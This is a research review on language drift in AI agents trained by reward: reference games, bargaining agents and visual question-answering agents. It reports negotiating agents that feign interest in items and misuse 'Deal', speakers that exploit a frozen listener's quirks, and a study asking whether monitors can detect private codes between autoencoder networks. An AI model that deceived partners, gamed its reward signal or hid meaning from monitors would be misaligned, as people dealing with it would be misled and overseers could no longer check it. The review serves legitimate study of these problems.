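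The better reason for concern is how the agents' convention formed. A human nickname has to make sense to a partner who starts with only English and the conversation so far, so it usually keeps some connection to the shape. Boyce and colleagues found that the descriptions least like other people's were also the hardest for newcomers to understand. The joint listener doesn't need that connection, because it gets the right answer after every round. It can learn to link a message to brightness just as well as to a hat, if the two occur together often enough. Training never required the messages to make sense to a listener who knew only English.

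People also return to fuller descriptions when they notice they have a new partner. The trained speaker receives no information about who is listening, so it sends a person the same caption it would send its partner. Someone who overhears an odd nickname can also tell that it is a nickname and ask about it, whereas "Mike has a hat" looks like a complete but unhelpful description.

### Choosing from a frozen captioner

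Of the speakers that wrote their own captions, the noisy-channel reranker did best with people. They scored 86 percent with its captions, a statistically significant improvement on the 78 percent they scored with the plain captioner's. They scored 87 percent with the program that chose among true human captions. People did slightly better with the reranker's captions than its own partner did.

Freezing the captioner does not guarantee this. The product-of-experts reranker also used a frozen captioner, and with λ = 0 its partner beat people by 11 points. The same speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. Its captioner could not learn a new use of "tree" during the game, so the reranker must have picked one of the captioner's mistakes. The 20 samples for each picture will often include some mistakes, and reward can favour the ones that the partner has learned to interpret.

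The two rerankers may differ because of how they use the pictures. The noisy-channel version must score a caption against each picture separately, which keeps its judgment close to which picture the caption fits better. The product-of-experts version first merges the pictures into one vector, so it can learn almost any association between a pair of pictures and a caption. This explanation is tentative because the order reversed when both chose among true human captions, with people scoring 93 percent with the product of experts and 88 percent with the noisy channel.

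Reranking can also only choose among the captions that were sampled. If the bear distinguishes the target and none of the 20 captions mentions it, the speaker cannot mention it either. Lazaridou and colleagues expect the method to do poorly with general language models such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

### A frozen listener as test and as reward

Lazaridou and colleagues found that the fixed listener's success significantly predicted people's success. For five of the seven speakers that combined captioning with reward, the two scores were within 2 points. For the other two, the fixed listener scored higher than people did, by 8 points for fine-tuning with a KL penalty and by 5 points for the product of experts with λ = 1.

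This made it a natural substitute for people during training, so they retrained four speakers with the fixed listener providing the reward.

| Speaker | Trained with joint listener: fixed / people | Trained with fixed listener: fixed / people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 77 / 69 | 81 / 75 |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 71 / 71 | 80 / 68 |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81 / 81 | 93 / 86 |
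| Noisy channel | 84 / 86 | 88 / 87 |

Three of the speakers improved with people, by 1 to 6 points. The multi-task speaker got worse, although a 3-point change is within the range of chance. The fixed listener also became a less accurate test. It overstated people's success by an average of 1.5 points when it only evaluated these speakers, and by an average of 6.5 points after they had trained on its choices. A speaker can adapt to a listener's quirks even when the listener is fixed.

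Wang, White and colleagues (2021) measured this one-sided adaptation in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. They trained a speaker to describe one of three pictures of coloured shapes, using only a frozen listener's success as the training signal. With only the 15 tokens used to describe shapes, the speaker scored 90 percent on new games with its training listener and 80 percent with a separately trained one. With a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, it scored 94 percent with its training listener but 36 percent with the other, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. Only 1 percent of the tokens it used were among the 15 for describing shapes.

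The problem arose because the listener was overconfident. It had learned only from sensible descriptions, yet it gave confident answers to messages unlike anything it had seen, and the speaker learned which nonsense produced the right answer. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues averaged the predictions of up to 30 separately trained listeners. These listeners agree only about ordinary descriptions, so strange messages earn less reward. The share of tokens from the shape vocabulary rose to 48 percent, and the speaker did much better with unfamiliar listeners. The speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues had more constraints keeping their messages close to English, which may be why they exploited their fixed listener less.

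A much larger pretrained model can improve substantially by training with a frozen listener. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe a marked object in a photograph. The reward came from a frozen copy of the same model, which had to point to the object, and a KL penalty limited the change in wording. From its descriptions, people found the right object 86.0 percent of the time, up from 75.2 percent before training. The descriptions also grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words. Human descriptions of the same objects used 3.4 words and had a success rate of 92.5 percent.

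One reward from the same frozen model made descriptions less useful to people. It rewarded only the words up to the moment when the listener first picked the right object, which cut descriptions to two words. A different model, Qwen2.5-VL, did about as well with these as with the original descriptions (46.2 percent against 45.7), but people's success fell from 75.2 to 66.8 percent. Wright and Suhr point out that their frozen listener can interpret references that people cannot, such as coordinates. Testing descriptions on an outside model can therefore fail to show that they have become harder for people to understand.

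Rewards can also come directly from people, which no longer requires an impractical amount of data. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) reports that a speaker learned significantly more from human listeners than from an automated one, although the automated listener also helped. After training on human judgements of only 200 descriptions, the speaker outperformed GPT-4o when paired with human listeners.

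Replacing a trained partner with an outsider also helps check tools that translate a model's internal state into English. In a natural language autoencoder, one network writes an explanation of a language model's internal activity, and a second network tries to reconstruct that activity from the text. The two train together, like a speaker and its joint listener. Denamganaï proved in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that no measure of reconstruction can be used to detect a private convention between them, for much the same reason that task reward cannot be used to detect the rotated names of the four balls.

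Denamganaï then swapped in a reader that had never trained with the writer. Readers had to use the writer's explanation to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of closely matched false ones. For the autoencoder built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reader did no worse than the original. For the Gemma-3-12B one, the original reader did better than the outside one when the accounts appeared in their original wording, a sign of a private convention. The main weakness of both autoencoders was that even their own readers could barely tell the true accounts from the false ones, which private conventions did not explain.

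## Negotiation: when "deal" does not mean agreement

In the games so far, speaker and listener shared the same goal, so a speaker had nothing to gain by misleading its partner. Misleading a partner can pay off in a negotiation, so an odd message may be a tactic expressed in ordinary English. The agents of Lewis and colleagues sometimes showed interest in items that were worth nothing to them, a familiar bargaining tactic. They also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which is harder to classify and frustrated the people bargaining with them.

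### Books, hats and balls

Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. Some items are worth something to both players, so the players cannot both score 10. They exchange free-text messages until one of them marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters who gets what. If the entries differ, both score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

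Lewis and colleagues paid people online to play, and collected 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 different combinations of pools and values. The dialogues averaged 6.6 messages, and the messages averaged 7.6 words. The players agreed on a division in 80.1 percent of the dialogues.

A model that learned to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues then trained it to negotiate better, using its own score as the reward. It bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations. After every four updates on reward, they updated it once on human dialogue.

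Both precautions were meant to keep the messages in English. When both agents learned from reward, their messages diverged from human language. Unlike the translator that learned what "punk" meant, a frozen partner cannot adjust, so it answers garbled text with whatever reply a model of human dialogue happens to give. The imitation updates make the agent more likely to produce human messages again. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trained new agents on the same game and also found training unstable when the partner was not fixed.

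### The exchange that made headlines

In the summer of 2017, some garbled text that predated these changes became famous. An agent called Bob wrote "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. An agent called Alice answered "balls have zero to me to me", and kept repeating "to me". Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) printed the exchange in June. By the start of August, news outlets were reporting that Facebook, where the researchers worked, had shut the agents down for inventing a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), which set out to correct the story, reported that an Australian television channel had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency".

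The researchers had changed the training, not shut anything down in alarm. Mike Lewis gave the reason in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, which quotes him as saying "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". His co-author Dhruv Batra objected to the coverage in a post reproduced in Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017). He wrote that, by the standard of those reports, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine.

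The Register attributed the garbling to a software bug, but Batra said in The Week that "there was no reward to sticking to English", which is the general problem with rewarding only the outcome.

It is unclear how much the garbled messages communicated. A Facebook spokesperson told Nextgov that conversations like Bob and Alice's sometimes ended in a deal. Batra gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. But Alice wrote "to me" seven or eight times in every message, in a game with at most seven items, so the repeats almost certainly did not stand for a number of items. The linguist Mark Liberman wrote in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* that the messages reminded him of what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense.

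This was structural drift, whatever information the messages carried. Any fluency score would have flagged it, and no reader would have mistaken it for ordinary English. Lewis and colleagues reported in a blog post that the agents that later bargained with people wrote so well that most people did not realise they were talking to a program. The problem with "deal" arose in these readable conversations and received little press coverage.

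### "Deal", followed by a counter-offer

Lewis and colleagues describe the false openings as a common error of the agent that combined reinforcement learning with planning. Before each message, a planning agent drafts ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the highest average score. The same network writes both sides of the simulation because it learned to predict both sides of the human dialogues.

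They give no example of the error and do not count how often it occurred. In an invented example, a person offers the agent a hat and wants to keep everything else. The agent replies, "Deal. I'll take the hat and both balls." In English, "Deal" means the agent accepts the offer, but the agent then rejects it by claiming the balls as well.

Their explanation begins with the human data, where messages that start with "I agree" often come at the end of a dialogue and partners rarely reply with more bargaining. People stop bargaining because they have settled the terms. A model that only predicts the next words can learn the pattern without learning the reason for it, and then it will simulate partners who stop bargaining whenever they read "I agree".

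Suppose a counter-offer is worth 8 points to the agent if the partner accepts it, and the agent otherwise gets a deal worth 4. The planner's calculation, with made-up chances of acceptance, looks like this.

| Candidate message | Simulated partner accepts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll take the hat and both balls." | 30% | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 |
| "Deal. I'll take the hat and both balls." | 60% | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 |

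The agent sends the second message. A person who reads it notices the contradiction, and is no more likely to accept than before.

This account is plausible, but Lewis and colleagues offer it as one possible explanation and don't test it. A simple test would be to delete the opening words from such messages and see whether the simulated partner accepts less often.

The agent also used "deal" in its ordinary sense. In another published dialogue, a person proposed to take all the books and leave the rest, the agent answered "Deal", and both sides entered that division. So "deal" still signalled agreement when it stood alone, but had gained a second use at the start of a counter-offer.

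### Lying depends on the ordinary meaning

In the dialogue that Lewis and colleagues print, the agent feigned interest in books it didn't need. The pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for the hats alone and gave up the books. The person accepted, and the agent scored 10 points to the person's 6.

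Giving up the books looks like a concession only if the person took the first demand as a sign that the agent valued them. People normally read such a demand that way, and the tactic would fail if they didn't. Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive". One could quibble with this, since an agent that always opened with a large demand would produce the same dialogue by accident, and an offer is not strictly a false statement. But the words kept their meanings whether or not the agents were deceiving anyone.

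The person in this dialogue may have told a plainer lie. They rejected the first offer, saying the ball would not give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them.

One way to distinguish deception from changed meaning is to imagine that the partner can see the speaker's private values. Feigning interest in the books would then fail, because the partner would know they are worth nothing to the speaker. But the false "deal" would be just as odd as before. It conceals nothing, since the counter-offer that contradicts it is in the same message.

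Like a lie, the false "deal" depends on honest use of the word. If the explanation above is right, it works on the simulated partner only because people use "deal" to close a bargain. But a lie about having agreed succeeds when the partner thinks the speaker has agreed, and here the speaker's next sentence rules that out. The phrase just happens to make acceptance more likely in simulation, which is not what "deal" does in English. This is semantic drift on the speaker's side alone, because the frozen partner never learned a new meaning.

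Some nearby cases are harder to call. All but the second are invented.

| Message | What follows | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "I need the books", when they are worth nothing to the speaker | The partner pays for them with a hat | Lie, with the ordinary meaning |
| "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", after a different offer | More bargaining | Ordinary English, since "ok" can simply acknowledge an offer |
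| "Deal" | The speaker makes a new demand in its next message | Going back on an agreement if it happens once, changed use if it happens every time |
| "Deal" | The speaker enters a different division from the one offered | False promise or mistake |
| "Deal" | Both sides enter the speaker's own earlier demand | Private meaning shared by the pair |

In the fourth case the entries conflict, so both players score zero. The rules therefore give an agent no reason to falsely accept an offer and then enter something else. In the last case both players score, and the reward gives them no reason to stop.

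The third case shows that the boundary can depend on how often something happens, and the same is true of lies. If an agent writes "I need" about every item, a partner that keeps learning will stop treating the phrase as evidence of value, and it will eventually carry no information. Freezing the partner prevents a new shared meaning from forming, but the partner also never learns to discount the phrase, so a bluff that works once can keep working for the rest of training.

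### More deals in simulation, fewer with people

The planning agents use the same networks as the agents without planning and differ only in how they choose messages. Lewis and colleagues report no perplexity for the planning agents, but they measured where each agent ranked the message a person had actually sent among 2,083 human messages. A lower number means a more human-like choice.

| Agent | Perplexity | Rank of the human message | Deals with the imitation model | Deals with people | Agent's score in deals with people |
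|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.47 | 522 | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.86 | 518 | 89.9% | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Imitation and planning | – | 844 | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | – | 860 | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The two perplexities therefore do not apply to the messages of the agent that misused "deal". Its messages came from a search for high scores, and the ranking suggests the search moved them much further from human choices than reinforcement learning had.

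Even an agent with the habit built into its network might have a normal-looking perplexity. Suppose that every human dialogue contains one message consisting of "Deal". The imitation model gives a probability of 0.9 to the message ending there, and the drifted agent gives 0.45, because half the time it would go on to a counter-offer. Halving the probability adds ln 2 to the dialogue's negative log-probability, as it did for the agent that wrote nonsense half the time. Spread over about 50 words, this raises perplexity from 5.47 to 5.55, about a fifth of the rise that Lewis and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning.

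The last agent made deals with the imitation model 94.4 percent of the time but with people only 57.2 percent of the time. In the image game, a similar gap between the training partner and people was a sign of pragmatic drift. It can't be one here, because a person who understands an offer perfectly can still refuse it.

Lewis and colleagues think that is mostly what happened. The agent with both methods bargained harder, with 7.2 turns per conversation against 5.3 for the imitation agent, and tended to rephrase the same demand in each message. The imitation model usually gave way, but people often preferred zero points to giving in to an opponent who would not compromise. The agent scored 8.0 points when it got a deal, but its average with people over all conversations, including failed ones, was 4.6, about the same as the imitation agent's 4.7.

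The published figures do not show how much of the fall came from confusion. A conversation counts as a deal only if both sides enter the same division, so the failures include both people who walked away and pairs whose entries did not match. Separate counts would help distinguish hard bargaining, which would mainly produce walkaways, from a misunderstood "deal", which would be more likely to produce mismatches.

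### Training with a more stubborn partner

Chawla and colleagues later tested the hard-bargaining explanation more directly. They argue that the imitation model is too agreeable, because about 80 percent of the dialogues it learned from end in a deal. In one of their examples, a hat was worth 7 of the imitation model's 10 points. The model gave the hat away, accepted two books worth nothing to it, and scored zero. An agent that trains with such a partner gains little by learning to compromise.

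They trained six agents, which differed in their reward and in their frozen training partner. The selfish reward was the agent's own score, as before. The fair reward was

U = *x* − 0.75 |*x* − *y*|,

where *x* is the agent's score and *y* is the partner's. A split of 8 points to 2 is worth 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 under this rule, and a split of 6 to 6 is worth the full 6. A training conversation that reached 20 messages ended with zero points for both. About 100 people then bargained with each agent, and the table gives the percentage of conversations that ended without a deal.

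| Partner in training | Selfish reward | Fair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| Agent trained on the fair reward | 24.4% | 6.0% |
| Agent trained on the selfish reward | 9.7% | 5.2% |

The agent at the top left follows the standard method. Replacing its agreeable partner with a stubborn one halved the failures, with no change in the reward. People also scored higher against this second agent, averaging 6.2 points rather than 4.7, and the agent's own score did not fall.

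These results make hard bargaining a good explanation for many of the failed deals, but they do not rule out some contribution from misused words. Chawla and colleagues did not count false acceptances, and a partner that keeps bargaining would also stop rewarding an agent for a misleading "I agree". Their agents also did not plan ahead, while the agent with the habit that Lewis and colleagues describe did.

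The narrower lesson, that an agent can learn the weaknesses of one frozen partner, has held up with much larger models. In *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), language models closed 86 to 90 percent of deals in this game with their training partner, but 46 to 56 percent with a copy of themselves.

### Winning with five sentences

Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case of the same weakness. They trained an agent word by word on this game, with the same ratio of four reward updates to one imitation update. After training, the agent used only five different responses across all the test games, yet it made a deal with the simulated partner 86 percent of the time.

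In one game, the hat was worth 7 points to the agent, the ball 3 and the books nothing. The agent wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times. The simulated partner refused, then insisted it had to have the hat, then wrote "Okay." The agent scored all 10 points and its partner scored 4.

The words in these messages kept their ordinary meaning. "I need the hat and ball" is good English and honest by the standards of bargaining. The agent had found that the simulated partner gives in if it repeats the same demand often enough, whereas a person would understand the demand and probably leave.

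Their remedy was the agent mentioned earlier that chooses among internal actions. It first picks an action *z* based on the conversation so far, *c*, with probability p(*z* | *c*), and then words the message *x* with probability p(*x* | *z*). An action consists of ten choices with 20 options each, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. The agent learns what the actions stand for while learning to imitate people, without any labels.

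Because reinforcement learning changes only p(*z* | *c*), the agent needs no imitation updates during this stage. The agent also makes fewer choices, because it chooses once per message instead of once per word. In a human dialogue of average length, each side writes about 25 words but only three or four messages. Having fewer choices makes it easier to work out which ones earned the reward.

| Agent | Perplexity | Average score | Deals with the simulated partner | Distinct responses |
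|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, before reward | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word by word, after reward | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Internal actions, before reward | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Internal actions, after reward | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The agent with internal actions scored almost as well and used 202 different responses. According to Zhao and colleagues, it asked about its partner's preferences, varied its offers and held out for the items that mattered most. But it depended on a penalty during imitation that kept its choice of action from becoming too predictable. Without the penalty, the agent had little variety to learn from, and its best average score was 4.23.

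### What the reward–perplexity curve can certify

To draw the curve of reward against perplexity mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues save each agent at many points during training. For every saved version *i*, they record its perplexity on human test dialogues, *p*ᵢ, and its average reward in the test games, *R*ᵢ. The height of the curve at a perplexity limit *x* is

y(*x*) = max { *R*ᵢ : *p*ᵢ < *x* }.

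Among the four versions in the table, the agent with internal actions reaches 7.27 with a limit of 6.2. Only the untrained version of the word-by-word agent meets that limit, and it reaches 3.75. If the limit rises to 8.3, the word-by-word agent narrowly leads with 7.61.

A high point on the left of the curve represents an agent that earns a high reward and still predicts human dialogue well. The curve made the problem with the five-response agent visible even though each response was fluent, because an agent that expects only five sentences is bound to predict varied human dialogue badly.

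The vertical axis is weaker evidence, because the reward comes from the simulated partner. Zhao and colleagues did not test these negotiating agents with people, so the 202 responses might include some that work only on that partner. The formula also favours lucky results, because it keeps the best saved version under each limit. The curve therefore can never fall as the limit rises, even if the agent gets worse late in training.

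The curve also cannot show that "deal" still means agreement. Misusing the word barely changes perplexity, as the example with 50 words showed, and may increase the reward. An agent that learned to open its counter-offers with "Deal" could move up on the curve and hardly at all to the right.

The fixed wording step offers some protection that the curve does not measure. It learned to write whole messages from human dialogue, where few messages accept an offer and then reject it, so it should rarely write one that does. But the agent still learns from reward when to use each action. If the simulated partner concedes more readily after reading "Deal", the agent can learn to send that word alone and make a new demand in its next message, and both messages would be normal English.

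Researchers could check this more directly with the game's records. They could count how often both sides enter the offered division after an agent replies "deal" or "I agree", first when the agent negotiates with its training partner and then when it negotiates with people. Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report such a count.

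## Question-and-answer games about images, with people as partners

In visual dialogue, unlike in a negotiation, both players want the same result. A questioner that cannot see an image asks an answerer about it, then has to work out which image it is. People have played both roles in live games with trained agents. Self-play helped pairs of agents, but it brought no measurable benefit to people who questioned the trained answerer. One explanation is that most of the agents' gain came from the questioner, which the person had replaced. This fits the results better than the idea that the agents had developed a private code.

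### From human dialogues to self-play

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the game that most later work uses. Both agents read a one-sentence caption, but only the answerer sees the image. They exchange ten questions and answers. A vision network turns the image into a list of numbers, *y*, and after each round *t* the questioner makes a prediction of that list, ŷₜ. Both agents receive the reward

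rₜ = ℓ(ŷₜ₋₁, *y*) − ℓ(ŷₜ, *y*),

where ℓ is the distance between two lists. An exchange earns a positive reward if it brings the prediction closer to the image. Over ten rounds the middle terms cancel, which leaves ℓ(ŷ₀, *y*) − ℓ(ŷ₁₀, *y*), the improvement on the guess from the caption alone. As in the other games, the wording does not enter the reward.

Das and colleagues first trained two agents without any English, on 64 simple objects. When the answerer had at least 64 symbols, it learned to ignore the question and name the whole object with one symbol. For photographs, they therefore started from VisDial, a collection of ten-round conversations between pairs of people about 68,000 images. Both agents imitated these conversations for 15 passes through the data, then switched gradually to self-play. At first they imitated people for nine rounds and learned from reward only in the tenth.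 With each further pass, one more round moved from imitation to reward.

After self-play, the questioner's prediction ranked the right image over 3 percentile points higher among about 9,500 test images, and the answerer gave fewer safe replies such as "I can't see". Das and colleagues also asked people to read the agents' conversations and guess the image from a set of 16. The right image's average rank in their guesses was 3.70 when the agents had only imitated people and 2.73 after self-play. Das and colleagues concluded that the agents "do not deviate off English". The readers had no history with the agents, so their guesses are good evidence that the messages were informative in their ordinary sense, although the readers only observed two agents talking to each other.

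### When people asked the questions

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people ask the questions and an AI agent answer them. In each game, a person read a machine-written caption, looked at a pool of similar images and asked the agent nine questions. The person then clicked on images until they found the right one. The agent was either the version from Das and colleagues trained only by imitation or the one also trained through self-play. For each version, 28 people played ten games, for a total of 560 games.

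People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation answerer and 7.19 with the self-play answerer, with 95 percent margins of error of 0.53 and 0.55. The difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that self-play did better on a second measure, the average of 1 divided by the number of guesses, but they report a slightly lower score for it (0.25 against 0.27, where higher is better). That difference is also within the margin of error.

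They tested the same answerers with artificial questioners. The table gives the average number of guesses for all six pairings.

| Questioner | Imitation answerer | Self-play answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent, imitation only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent, self-play | 4.7 | 4.7 |

In the table, training both agents by self-play cut the average from 5.6 guesses to 4.7. Replacing only the answerer saved 0.3 guesses when the questioner was trained by imitation and none when it was trained by self-play. A person who takes over as questioner could therefore expect to save about 0.3 guesses at best. This suggests a narrower conclusion than the disconnect Chattopadhyay and colleagues see between progress among agents and progress with people.

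The experiment was too small to detect a saving of 0.3 guesses. Combining the two margins gives a 95 percent interval for the effect of self-play on people that runs from about 0.4 fewer guesses to 1.1 more. Detecting a saving as small as 0.3 four times out of five would take roughly 13 times as many games. The true interval may be wider, since each person played ten games and games by the same person are not fully independent. Still, the data make it unlikely that people saved anything close to the 0.9 guesses that the pair of agents saved.

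### Private code, better guessing or repeated questions

The self-play questioner needed 4.7 guesses both with the answerer it had trained with and with one it had not. If self-play had given the two agents a private code, the questioner should have done worse with the unfamiliar answerer. The agents outperformed people, which in the image game was a possible sign of pragmatic drift. But a private code is not needed to explain the gap, because the two imitation-only agents, which had never trained together, also beat people by 1.3 guesses. Players rated both answerers about equally for accuracy, fluency, understanding of their questions and three other qualities.

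The cross-play result has a weakness, because a questioner that makes little use of the answers will do equally well with any answerer. Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues, in *The Devil is in the Details*, found signs of this in the agents of Das and colleagues. They measured the percentile at which each questioner ranked the right image, both with only the caption and after ten rounds of questions. The imitation questioner scored 89.1 from the caption alone and 91.2 after ten rounds. The self-play questioner scored 95.7 from the caption alone and slightly lower after ten rounds.

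The self-play questioner was therefore 6.6 points ahead before the conversation started. Its advantage must have come largely from guessing better from captions, a skill that the self-play stage also trained directly by showing the guessing part the true list of numbers. Testoni and colleagues built another guesser that read only the caption, using a pretrained sentence encoder, and it scored 96.9, so a high score in this game doesn't require dialogue.

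When people read the conversations and did the guessing for Das and colleagues, they did better with conversations from self-play, so the questioner's better guessing cannot fully explain the improvement. Its questions had probably improved too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that the imitation questioner tended to repeat itself and that the self-play questioner's questions were more relevant to the image. Better guessing and better questions are both improvements in the questioner, so neither could help a person who asked their own questions.

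Repeated questions were still common after self-play. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) counted 6.57 different questions per ten rounds before self-play and 6.70 after, so self-play did not cause the repetition and did little to reduce it. The repetition did not directly affect people who asked their own questions, but it could have hurt them indirectly, since an answerer that keeps getting the same questions in training gets little training on others.

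Murahari and colleagues tested this idea by training the questioner to vary its questions. They first penalised it when its internal state vector, a list of numbers, pointed in a similar direction in successive rounds. The questioner learned to flip the direction back and forth and repeated its questions in alternate rounds. Rewarding changes in the vector's length worked better and raised the count to 8.19 different questions. People rated the conversations as more fluent, consistent and detailed. But the more varied practice did not make the answerer significantly better than ordinary self-play did at answering questions that people had asked.

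People may also have adapted to whichever answerer they had, which could have hidden a difference between the two. Most of their questions were yes-or-no questions, and some players typed single words such as "people". Chattopadhyay and colleagues allowed each person only ten games to limit this adaptation. If it did hide an advantage, that advantage should have appeared in the first games, before people had adapted. But the two answerers did about equally well throughout, apart from a slight lead for the imitation answerer in the fifth game. With 28 people per answerer, only a large early advantage would have been noticeable.

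The results indicate that most of the agents' gain came from the questioner. They don't show whether the answers kept their exact meaning, because the artificial questioner hardly needed the answers and the players' ratings are only a rough check. A direct test would compare answers with the images before and after self-play, for example by counting how often "yes" is true when someone asks whether there is a dog.

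### When people gave the answers

Changes in an agent's language can make people do worse in this kind of game. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, reversed the roles, so that people answered an agent's questions. Their questioner saw the whole pool of images and got no caption, which made the answers matter more. It first learned to ask single questions that people had written about pairs of similar images. Then it learned from reward to hold longer conversations with a frozen answerer.

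They compared three questioners. The first had only imitated human questions. The second had a standard design, and reward could change every part of it. The third chose what to ask by setting 128 internal variables, each with four options, and a frozen part turned those settings into a worded question. Zhao and colleagues used a similar design for negotiation. The perplexity in the table is measured on the agent's own questions, using a language model trained on human questions.

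| Questioner | Right image with the frozen answerer | Perplexity | Right image with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18% | 2.72 | 22.92% |
| Standard design, reward changes every part | 78% | 40.66 | 44.90% |
| Separate intent, frozen wording | 53% | 2.55 | 69.39% |

The first two columns come from games with nine images and nine questions, but people answered only four questions per game, so comparisons are fair only within a column. The standard questioner beat the one with frozen wording by 25 points when the frozen answerer replied, but lost by 24 points when people did. The nine-image game is the most striking case. In five other versions, the questioner with frozen wording also did better with the frozen answerer.

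The human percentages match 11 games out of 48, 22 out of 49 and 34 out of 49. If those were the actual counts, the 24-point difference between the last two is about 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference, though its size is uncertain.

In these games, self-play added to imitation did help people, most of all when it did not change the wording. Much of the benefit again came from better guessing. In a comparison averaged over several versions of the game, accuracy rose from 72 to 78 percent when the questioner learned only to use the answers better, and to 81 percent when it could also change what it asked.

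The standard questioner's drift was mostly structural and showed up in its perplexity score. A milder drift did not show up in the score when Cogswell and colleagues let reward change the part of their own design that controls wording. Perplexity stayed about the same (2.54 against 2.57), but when they read the questions, they found them somewhat less understandable.

### Training with several partners

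Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, proposed a remedy that changes the agents' training partners but not their design. They compare a pair of agents to twins who develop a language that only they understand. People who have to talk with a whole community would find it very inefficient to keep a private language for each acquaintance. So Agarwal and colleagues trained one questioner with three answerers, or three questioners with one answerer, in the game of Das and colleagues. For each batch of images, the program picked one of the three at random to talk with the single agent on the other side, and the two learned from reward.

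This can work because a private meaning has to succeed with most partners, not just one. The equations for the game with two buttons show how. If a speaker names the right button with probability 0.6 and its only listener follows the English meaning with probability 0.2, the pair ends up with the words reversed, because the two probabilities sum to less than 1. If two more listeners join, each following English with probability 0.8, the listeners' average rises to 0.6. The speaker moves according to that average, so it moves towards English. Each listener moves in the direction set by the speaker, so the first listener returns to English too.

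To see whether the agents' language had suffered, Agarwal and colleagues had 61 people rank conversations from four systems on 102 images, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). They also had each answerer rank 100 possible answers to a question and averaged the reciprocal of the rank it gave the human answer.

| Training | Human answer, average of 1/rank | Relevance of questions | Relevance of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
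| Imitation only | 0.610 | 1.97 | 2.09 |
| Self-play, one pair | 0.459 | 3.57 | 3.77 |
| Self-play, one questioner and three answerers | 0.601 | 2.20 | 2.28 |
| Self-play, three questioners and one answerer | 0.590 | 2.24 | 1.84 |

The groups recovered nearly all the quality that the single pair had lost, and they identified images about as well as the pair. The people who judged the answers could see the image, so their rankings reflect meaning as well as grammar. These judges did not play the game, so the study does not show whether a person would succeed with these agents as partners.

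The single pair's English was also broken. One question read "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answer was "you couldn't be late teens, his". Das and colleagues had found their single pair's language readable after a similar training schedule. The two teams used different network designs, but neither study shows whether that explains the difference. Either way, the evidence that the remedy works is strongest for garbled language and much weaker for fluent sentences with altered meanings.

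Fewer training updates per agent might explain part of the improvement. All the systems trained for the same total time, so each of three answerers got about a third of the updates that a lone answerer would. But an agent that was the only one in its role still got the full number, and it improved too. The single answerer with three questioners had the best rank for relevance, 1.84, against 3.77 for the answerer paired with one questioner.

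A group of partners protects less well when its members share the same faults. All three partners began as copies of one imitation-trained model. In the two-button game, three listeners that all start at 0.2 average 0.2, and they reverse the words just as a single listener does. A group can also settle on a code that works for all its members but for nobody else. Jacob and colleagues, who used several tasks instead of several partners, consider the two remedies complementary and suggest combining them.

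### Sketches that strangers can read

*Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) examines whether separate groups of agents come to understand each other. A sender sees an image and draws 20 straight strokes, and a receiver uses the sketch to pick an image of the same kind from ten candidates. The images are handwritten digits in one experiment and small photographs of objects and animals in another. Every agent learns both roles and trains only within its own group. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size and stopped training each one when its members understood one another at a fixed rate, so that larger groups would not simply be better at the game.

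| Images | Success within a group | Strangers, groups of 1 | Strangers, largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95% | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) |
| Photographs | 60% | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) |

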